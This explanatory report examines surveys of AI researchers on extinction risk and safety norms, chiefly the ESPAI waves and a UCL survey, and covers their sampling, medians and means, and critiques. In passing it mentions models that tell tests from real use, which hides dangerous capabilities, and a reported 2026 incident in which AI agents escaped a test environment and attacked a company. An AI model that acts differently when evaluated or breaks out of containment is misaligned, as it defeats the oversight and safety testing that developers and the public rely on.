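# What leading machine learning researchers think about AI existential risk and safety norms

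## Who the researchers are and what they are asked about

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The chatbots, image generators and coding agents of the 2020s all use it. Some of the people who build and study such systems think that future AI could cause human extinction, while others regard the idea as science fiction or as a distraction from existing harms. Both sides cite what "leading AI researchers" believe.

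Around 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, according to Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One of his questions concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie described his respondents only as working "in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Later polls have reached thousands of people, most prominently the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts has run since 2016, but exactly who answers these polls is still in question.

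Three questions about these researchers are worth answering: what they think about AI existential risk and the rules their field should follow, whether those views predict what they do, and how much their opinion should count when somebody has to enforce the rules.

### The terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. If people survived but machines permanently took over every important decision, that would count as such a loss. The 2023 round of ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), combined both outcomes in one question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

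Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass death, that humanity could still recover from. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential. There is no agreed threshold, and each study sets its own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes its levels of harm in terms of physical injury, damaged infrastructure, financial loss and intangible damage, such as to rights and democracy, so an event could rank high for reasons other than deaths.

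The word "risk" has a narrow and a wide definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. By that definition, a researcher can think extinction is unlikely and still count it among the largest risks because it would be so severe. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, prefer to define risk more widely as a possible threat to anything people value, which includes lost livelihoods as well as extinction.

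Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. These intentions can conflict, so a model that does what its developer wants may refuse a user's request. Alignment differs from control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also keep an unaligned one under control. It is disputed whether any measures would be enough for very capable systems. A researcher who thinks alignment is unsolved may therefore worry little about extinction if she trusts the other safeguards.

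A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what a developer or researcher must do to limit harm from AI. For example, a company should test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The developer first identifies a capability it fears, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much help is too much. It then runs tests such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with, say, only the internet. If the result reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back.

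Bengio and colleagues call these conditional promises if-then commitments. Developers set them out in documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, most of them frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. That year, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Most risk management of this sort was still voluntary in February 2026, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

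### Five groups that share a name

Venue authors are researchers who have published at a leading AI conference or journal. Pollsters favour this group because they can use public publication lists to decide whom to invite. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) drew its sample from two conferences. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) kept anyone who had published at one of five conferences or who identified as an AI researcher. The venues are highly selective, but their authors need not be eminent, and the median respondent in the 2023 ESPAI had worked in their area of AI for five years.

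People who write AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, form a much wider group. O'Donovan and colleagues searched the repository arXiv for papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from January 2020 to February 2024, and found 165,226 different authors. Some of them work in other sciences and use AI as a tool, as a chemist might to screen molecules, and some are social scientists who study AI. Of those who answered their survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

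At the other extreme, Müller and Bostrom surveyed only the most-cited scientists. They took the hundred AI authors with the most citations in May 2013, removed those who had died and added the next names to restore the total. The group was senior, older than the average academic and heavily American. Older work has had more time to collect citations, so a list based on career totals may lag behind the field. Only 29 of the hundred replied, so one person changing their answer would have moved a percentage by more than three points.

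AI safety specialists work mainly on preventing harm from AI, through technical research or policy. People seldom devote their careers to a danger they think is imaginary, so one would expect them to be more worried than other AI researchers. They have also spent the most time on the arguments, and a poll of specialists cannot show how much each of these explains their concern. The category is also loosely defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts policy advisers and governance specialists among its experts and let people nominate themselves if they had two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions, so someone could qualify without ever having trained a model.

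Employees of frontier developers can see things outsiders can't, such as unreleased models and internal test results. They also have the most to lose by speaking, since their pay depends on the company's success and their contracts may bind them to confidentiality. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They warn that it may become harder to hear from these people as research moves into companies with reasons for secrecy. Employees are also hard to survey because companies do not share the staff lists that a pollster would need.

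One person can belong to several groups. Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Grace and colleagues also name him among the hundreds of survey participants they thank. The groups still differ in how people join them, what members get to see and what they stand to gain, and any of these differences could affect opinion.

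The Müller and Bostrom poll combined four quite different groups under the label "experts". The first had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, where many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford and was committed to the view that the field should aim for general intelligence. The other two were the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors. The Oxford group had met the pollsters in person, and 65% of them responded, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the most-cited authors supplied 29. The poll's pooled figures for "experts" therefore lean towards people who had gathered to discuss general AI, and nobody could infer from them what the most-cited scientists thought.

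"Leading" is also ambiguous. It can mean cited, senior or well placed, and these don't always go together. The head of an AI company may have published little, and a much-cited professor may never have seen a frontier model before its release. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence public warning, include both Turing Award winners and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sometimes researchers are called leading because they published at a leading conference. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) begins with what "many leading AI researchers" expect, then reports interviews with twenty-five people. Interviews on that scale are a good way to learn how researchers reason, but a poor way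 to learn what share of a field holds a view.

### Belief, endorsement, adherence and enforcement

A belief about risk is a judgement of how likely or how bad an outcome is. Endorsement means saying that a norm is right. Adherence means doing what the norm requires, as shown by conduct rather than self-description. Enforcement means checking adherence and imposing consequences for breaches.

Ana, a hypothetical researcher, runs safety tests at a frontier developer. She sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. In a survey, she strongly agrees, also sincerely, that companies should test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. Her employer has promised in a written policy to test the final version. Then a rival announces a product, and her managers bring the launch forward by two weeks. Ana breaks the norm she endorsed by skipping the biological-weapons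 tests on the final version and relying on results from an earlier one. Nobody outside the company checks, and neither she nor her employer faces any consequences.

Any one of these facts about Ana could change without the others changing. If a regulator had required the final results before launch, she would probably have run the tests, even if she thought the talk of extinction was nonsense. She could also keep her 10% estimate and reject the norm because she thinks the tests give false comfort. That would not be foolish, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed even in a test that the developer carried out faithfully.

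Surveys can measure the first two of these. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, for which 524 venue authors answered at least some questions in 2019, asked about trust and governance, and so measured endorsement. Finding out what the same people did at work takes other evidence, such as test reports and release dates. Similarly, a Frontier AI Safety Framework describes what a company plans to do, so it counts as an endorsement until somebody compares it with the company's conduct.

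Belief is hard to measure, and pollsters disagree about how to do it. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues ask for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how unsure they are. In their own survey, they asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, but argue that people who know the technology can still make better guesses than most. The two questions also measure different things, so a researcher could consistently name online fraud as her greatest worry and give extinction a 10% chance.

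### Medians, means and the people who do not answer

Suppose five researchers estimate the chance of extinction from AI at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%. The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted from lowest to highest, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of researchers, here 20%. If the highest estimate had been 11% instead of 84%, the median would still be 5% but the mean would fall to 5.4%.

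Answers about unlikely events tend to bunch near zero and cannot go below it, so a few high ones pull the mean above the median. Müller and Bostrom had the same problem when they asked respondents when they expected advanced AI, because the allowed years ran from 2012 to 5000 and left far more room for late answers than for early ones. Either figure is reasonable to report. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how high a minority's answers are, so headlines that quote 5% and 20% may be describing the same group of respondents.

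Non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't, is harder to deal with. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers reply and only 10% of the others do, the pollster receives 60 worried answers and 70 unworried ones, and concludes that 46% of the field is worried when the true share is 30%. Inviting 100,000 people at the same response rates would produce the same error with a smaller reported margin of error.

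Surveys of AI researchers usually have low response rates. Grace and colleagues heard from 15% of the people they contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7.6% started the questionnaire, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer questions about AI's dangers, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys instead over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

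Pollsters have some ways to limit and check for self-selection. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that the subject would neither attract nor repel anyone, and offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. They also looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection took place. No check can settle the matter entirely, because pollsters don't know how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

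## How the largest survey series measures belief in extinction risk

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times and describes it as the largest and longest-running survey of its kind. The first paper on it was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, published the *FAQ* in October 2025 to defend the survey's methods. Almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so when the answers change, either opinion has changed or different people have replied.

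| Wave | Venues | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

The HLMI dates and the 2024 risk figure come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, which reported them when the 2024 wave's results came out.

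### Who gets the questionnaire

For the first two waves, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added ICLR, a conference of similar standing; AAAI and IJCAI, which are slightly less prestigious and cover a wider range of AI; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the field's top journal. Most of these venues are conferences because most machine learning research appears at conferences rather than in journals.

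The survey team looks for an email address for every author and writes to each one individually. It does not circulate an open link, so researchers who are keen to give their views on AI risk cannot volunteer. The team announces the survey in advance, offers payment and sends many reminders. The reminders seem to raise the response rate substantially. Trial invitations in 2022 drew replies from 8–9% of recipients, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Payment is the main expense, since $50 each for 2,000 people comes to $100,000.

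Before each question goes out, volunteers work through it while saying aloud what they think it means. This is a common way to find wording that readers interpret differently from its author.

Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. At each stage, a computer randomly selects the next question, or which version of it to show, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This lets AI Impacts cover more topics without making the survey longer. It also lets AI Impacts test the effect of wording. If two random groups answer different versions of a question differently, the wording is the likely cause, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

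Putting a question to only some respondents makes its results less precise. In 2023, a question that went to a quarter of respondents received about 700 answers. With a sample of that size, a share near 50% could be off by almost four percentage points in either direction through chance alone. Refusals explain little of the small number of answers. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page.

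### When machines could do every task

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and they judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone has chosen to use it.

Some respondents get a fixed probability, such as 50%, and say how many years it will take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become that likely. Others get a fixed number of years, such as twenty, and give the probability that HLMI will exist by then. Answers in earlier waves depended partly on which format people got, so AI Impacts has kept both.

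Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps for turning thousands of these pairs into one forecast. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, which gives that person's probability for every year. The analyst then combines the curves. In the ESPAI papers, Grace and colleagues do this by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which the mean reaches 50%.

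Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. Carla gives it a 50% chance by 2045. Dev gives it only 10% by 2045 and does not reach 50% until 2150. Their probabilities for 2045 average 50%, so the combined forecast is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2045. Averaging the years in which each person reaches 50% would instead give 2075, because Dev's date is so much later than the others. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of very late dates.

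The combined figure also hides disagreement. In the 2023 wave, the combined chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027. The result would have been the same if every respondent had given it a 10% chance by then, or if a tenth of them had been certain and the rest had ruled it out. Individual respondents disagreed a lot, as AI Impacts noted in its summary of the results.

Both steps involve judgement. The analyst must choose a shape for the curves, and the shape determines how much probability falls after the last year a respondent considered. Such choices alone may explain small differences in published dates. For instance, Grace and colleagues say the 2023 forecast is thirteen years earlier than the 2022 one, which would put the 2022 date at 2060 rather than 2059.

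The change across the four waves is too large to dismiss in this way. In 2016, researchers collectively expected to wait 45 years for an even chance of HLMI, but by the end of 2024 they expected to wait 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when the expected date moved twelve years earlier in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, which probably contributed to the shift, although the survey can't establish the cause. The date then moved another five years earlier in the 2024 wave.

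AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI.

Respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come decades after HLMI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, the 50% date for automating all occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The gap was wider in the 2023 wave, when the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations. In 2022 it was more than a century, with a 50% date of 2164 for all occupations.

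The researchers behind the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and question wording may explain part of it. Differences between the respondents are an unlikely explanation, since the survey assigns the questions at random. One guess is that "every task" makes machine learning researchers think of the things their field measures, such as writing code or recognising images, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, judges and plumbers. They may never have reconciled the two, because their work doesn't require it.

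A government relying on the 2024 wave would think it had 18 years to prepare if it used the HLMI date and 74 if it used the occupations date. Neither date deserves much trust as a forecast, because a change of wording that should make no difference moves the answer by 56 years. The direction of change is more credible, since AI Impacts has kept each question's wording nearly constant and both dates have become earlier in every wave since 2022.

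### Good and bad outcomes from the same person

The oldest question about extinction, and the only one in the 2016 wave, concerns the long-run effects of HLMI. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the 2023 wave, 2,704 people answered it.

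| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Mostly good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100% because each person's five answers do. The medians add up to only 75%, so no respondent can have given the median answer to all five parts. Seeing what a typical person believes requires looking at how individuals combined their answers.

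About two-thirds of respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, meaning something like extinction. This group made up about a third of the whole sample. One of them might have given 35% to extremely good outcomes, 30% to mostly good, 20% to neutral, 10% to mostly bad and 5% to extremely bad.

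Many pessimists were also unsure. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts wrote that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. Sorting researchers into two camps is therefore misleading, because a large share would fit both if the test were whether they take an extreme outcome seriously.

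This question mentions human extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. One respondent could reasonably include a permanent worldwide dictatorship as well, while another could count only extinction. The 5% median therefore covers whatever each respondent considers comparable to extinction.

### Three versions of a more direct question

AI Impacts has since added questions that describe the outcome more precisely. The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The loss-of-control version asks about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

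Each respondent gets one of the three versions near the end of the survey. In 2023, about a quarter got the hundred-year version. About 95% of all respondents answered the version they received. Nearly everyone had also answered the question with five outcomes, so most respondents gave two separate judgements about something like extinction.

The median in 2023 was 5% for the general version, 5% for the hundred-year version and 10% for the loss-of-control version. The 10% is odd because the general version covers extinction from loss of control as well as from other causes, such as somebody using a fully obedient system to design a plague. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as the probability for loss of control alone, but the median was half as high.

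The two groups' answers were inconsistent with each other, although no individual's were, because nobody answered both versions. Psychologists have found the same pattern elsewhere. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, perhaps because the story is easier to imagine. The loss-of-control version describes a route to disaster, while a respondent who reads "AI advances" has to think of one.

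The difference between a median of 5% and a median of 10% is also smaller than it looks. People like round numbers, so many respondents answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and few answer anything in between. The median is at least 10% whenever half of the respondents answer 10% or more, so if that share rose from 48% to 51%, the median would probably rise from 5% to 10%.

The share of respondents who answer 10% or more varies less and is therefore more informative. In the 2023 wave, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

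AI Impacts draws the more modest conclusion from the medians that the typical researcher in its sample puts the risk at 5% or more. If the median chance of extinction within a hundred years is 5%, the median over all time should be at least 5%. Likewise, the chance of extinction from any AI-related cause should be at least as high as the chance from loss of control. Different groups answered each version of the question, but respondents were assigned at random, so one group's answers are evidence about the others' views.

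The 5% covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that would amount to the end of humanity even with some people still alive. A respondent who answers 10% may mean a 1% chance of literal extinction and a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose all influence, or the reverse. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot separate the two, and that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. News reports that shorten the result to "risk of extinction" leave out disempowerment, which may account for most of the answer.

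### The answers from December 2024

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people responded, a rate of about 10%, down from 15% a year earlier. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580, the same number it gives in its announcement. The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, so AI Impacts is wrong to call the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

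The risk figures available for this wave come from press reports. According to Portfolio, the general version of the extinction question had a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, the mean was 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least a 25% chance. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, has the same median and number of answers, and a mean rounded to 18%.

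A hypothetical example with five researchers reproduces this gap between median and mean. If they put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is about 18%. The 60% answer alone contributes 12 of those 18 percentage points.

The lowest estimate has almost no effect on the mean. If the researcher who said 0.1% had instead said one in a million, that estimate would be a thousand times lower, but the mean would drop by only 0.02 percentage points. A mean of probabilities therefore mostly reflects how worried the more worried researchers are, because differences among very low estimates barely change it.

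Another way to combine the five answers is the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product. For the original answers it is about 4%, but it falls to about 1% if the lowest answer becomes one in a million. The same five opinions can yield a "group estimate" of 4%, 10% or 18%, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. Someone deciding whether extinction deserves any attention might prefer the mean, because a substantial minority with high estimates is itself a reason to look into it.

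The published shares show roughly how much the mean of 18.2% depends on a minority of respondents. Of the pooled respondents, 49% answered below 10%, 25% answered between 10% and 25%, and 26% answered 25% or more. If the lowest group averaged 3% and the middle group averaged 12%, together they would contribute about 4.5 points to the mean. The highest group would have to contribute the remaining 14 points or slightly less, which would require an average answer of about 53%. Somewhat different assumptions would give a similar result. A quarter of the sample probably puts the odds of disaster somewhere near even, and about half think it unlikely.

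The 2024 figures are consistent with a modest increase in researchers' concern since 2023. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% is weak evidence of an increase, for the reason given above. The pooled share of answers of 10% or above is somewhat better evidence. At 51%, it is about as high as the highest share for any single question in 2023, so at least some versions of the question must have drawn a larger share of such answers than they had the year before. But a smaller proportion of the people invited took part in 2024, and if the researchers who dropped out were less worried than those who stayed, the pooled share would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

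In a separate question, respondents rated how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. The highest share, 83%, said that AI making false information easier to spread, for example through deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The share was between 69% and 72% for dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality. It was 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

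This ranking is consistent with the extinction answers, since a researcher can take other dangers seriously besides the one that worries her most. The ranking also covers only thirty years, while the extinction questions, except for the hundred-year version, have no time limit. Still, 46% is a large share for a scenario that has yet to happen on a large scale, and it is close to the share who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

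The sample probably misses more researchers at frontier developers than it once did. These companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years, and Portfolio reports that the survey team expects their researchers to be under-represented as a result. A list of the venues' authors from 2016 would have been a better guide to who was building the most advanced systems than a list from 2023. We can't tell from ESPAI whether the missing researchers would have raised or lowered the estimates.

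The answers are also old. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results would come "soon". Both press accounts date the publication to September 2026, some 21 months after the survey. When they answered, respondents had not used the AI systems of 2026 and did not know about the incident that July in which, according to SMARTmania, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Newspapers reported in the autumn of 2026 that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on this scale, but that figure reflects their views in December 2024.

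## Why other surveys seem to give different answers

In December 2024, about half of ESPAI's respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. Five months earlier, a team at University College London (UCL) had asked thousands of AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. People can use these figures to argue either that the field fears extinction or that it doesn't. The two surveys reached somewhat different people, but most of the gap comes from asking different questions.

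### A probability and a main worry

The UCL survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues invited a random sample from their list of preprint authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The first findings appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and the full analysis of researchers' worries followed in March 2026. The question about their main worry was open-ended, and 3,718 of the 4,260 people in the final dataset wrote a response.

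To turn the 3,718 replies into percentages, the team tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful and read the replies instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51. Each reply could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this sorting and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

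No worry dominated the replies. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%). More people worried about hype (5.1%) than about existential risk, which came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. With so many categories, every share was small, and the average was 2.7%.

The team coded worries about alignment and control separately from existential risk, at 4.0%. One of these respondents feared "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests. Between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents raised existential risk or alignment, depending on how many replies fell into both categories. The team also had a category for disempowerment (1.0%), which ESPAI's extinction questions include when it is permanent and severe. Adding that category and those for advanced AI (2.0%) and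 unspecified safety fears (1.6%) brings the total to 12% at most. Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", and these neighbouring categories are part of the reason. But even 12% is far below half, so the coding can't explain most of the gap.

Surveys can seem to disagree because they ask different questions. Researchers can estimate the probability of extinction without ranking it against other dangers, but they must choose one danger when asked for their main worry. Suppose a researcher gives extinction from AI a 10% chance at some point in the future and is certain that criminals are using AI to defraud people today. If she names criminals as her main worry, she would belong to the worried half in ESPAI and to the 97% in the UCL survey who did not name extinction.

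A small poll from October 2026 suggests that many real researchers answer as Farah does. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet only 20.4% chose misalignment as the biggest risk of the next ten years, while 37.9% chose misuse by people and 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. At least four in ten respondents must have found a major risk from self-improving AI plausible without choosing misalignment as the biggest risk. The same people answered both questions, so the gap between the two results can't come from surveying different populations.

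That 20.4% is also six times UCL's 3.4%, and broad categories probably explain some of the difference. Adding UCL's figures for malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation and fraud gives up to 32%, which is not far from the 37.9% who chose misuse in the Cybernews poll. Opinion may also have changed, since the poll came after the incidents of summer 2026. With 103 respondents, chance could shift the 20.4% by almost eight points in either direction.

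Farah's answers are logically consistent, but they may still look odd. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from online fraud, so we might expect her to name extinction first if she really believed her 10%. Researchers may produce probabilities when a pollster asks for them and otherwise ignore them. Or they may believe their probabilities but worry more about threats that are closer, more certain or easier to change, as many smokers know the odds but worry more about money. Neither survey can show which of these explains the researchers' answers.

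The two surveys mostly agree on the questions that can be compared more directly. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. About two-thirds of ESPAI's respondents expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones. Respondents to both surveys put false information at or near the top when given a list of concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists were classed as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public.

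Katja Grace doesn't dispute that extinction is seldom researchers' main concern. In a piece for AI Impacts defending ESPAI's methods, she writes that, anecdotally, AI researchers often express more concern about other issues. The two teams disagree more about which question is worth asking than about what researchers think.

### The charge that ESPAI invites speculation

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's framing undermines its value, because an organisation focused on existential risk asks for the probability of extinction and gives respondents no way to describe the risk differently. Some researchers whom AI Impacts invited to the 2023 wave made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions.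 He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

Dietterich is right about the question with five outcomes, because a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible has to imagine that it exists before answering. The three more direct questions about extinction don't have this condition, so she can answer 0%. Yet in 2023 none of the three had a lower median than "extremely bad" outcomes did, so the assumption doesn't seem to explain the high answers.

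Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions described no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction and were unclear about what the AI could do or when. He called such vague notions a smokescreen that draws attention away from urgent present problems. The general version of the extinction question is vague, but the version that names a mechanism, human inability to control AI, had a higher median. More detail might have raised the estimates further. This is also a weakness of the survey, because a good measure of belief shouldn't depend so much on wording.

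A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. They showed some respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

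Grace replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. She also notes that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had not. Her first point covers people who round a tiny number badly, but not people who have no number in mind until the question suggests a scale. The comparison between respondents is better evidence, although people who already fear AI are more likely to have thought about it.

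Dietterich objects more broadly that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and that nobody asks them to back up their answers. Grace largely agrees. She describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends responding to them with more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers. But she still defends the survey, because it disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because governments have to act on some guess about the future and may as well use an informed one.

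The first argument succeeds because a substantial minority of worried researchers is enough to refute "nobody", whatever the correct median is. The second argument depends on whether knowing how to build AI systems helps someone predict their effects on the world, which the survey can't establish.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that her team has little reason to please anyone because funding for this work is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The funders' opinions are a reason to read the survey questions closely,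 and the questions are public. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also take a position, concluding that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

### Who replied and who did not

AI Impacts also criticizes the UCL survey, partly for its response rate. Grace contrasts ESPAI's 15% response rate in 2023 with 4% for the UCL survey, but O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct because they count people at different stages.

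| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

ESPAI's 15% response rate includes everyone who entered any answer, so the closest UCL equivalent is the 7.6% who started. About 14% of people invited to ESPAI reached the last question, compared with 5.3% who completed the UCL survey. By either comparison, ESPAI's rate was two to three times UCL's, rather than nearly four times, as Grace's figures suggest.

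She also objects that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires, and 1,058 of the 5,318 are indeed missing from the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. The exclusions look like an ethical requirement, although they could still have changed the mix of opinions. A bigger concern is that 30% of the people who started the UCL questionnaire never finished it. In ESPAI, only about 5% of those who answered anything didn't finish.

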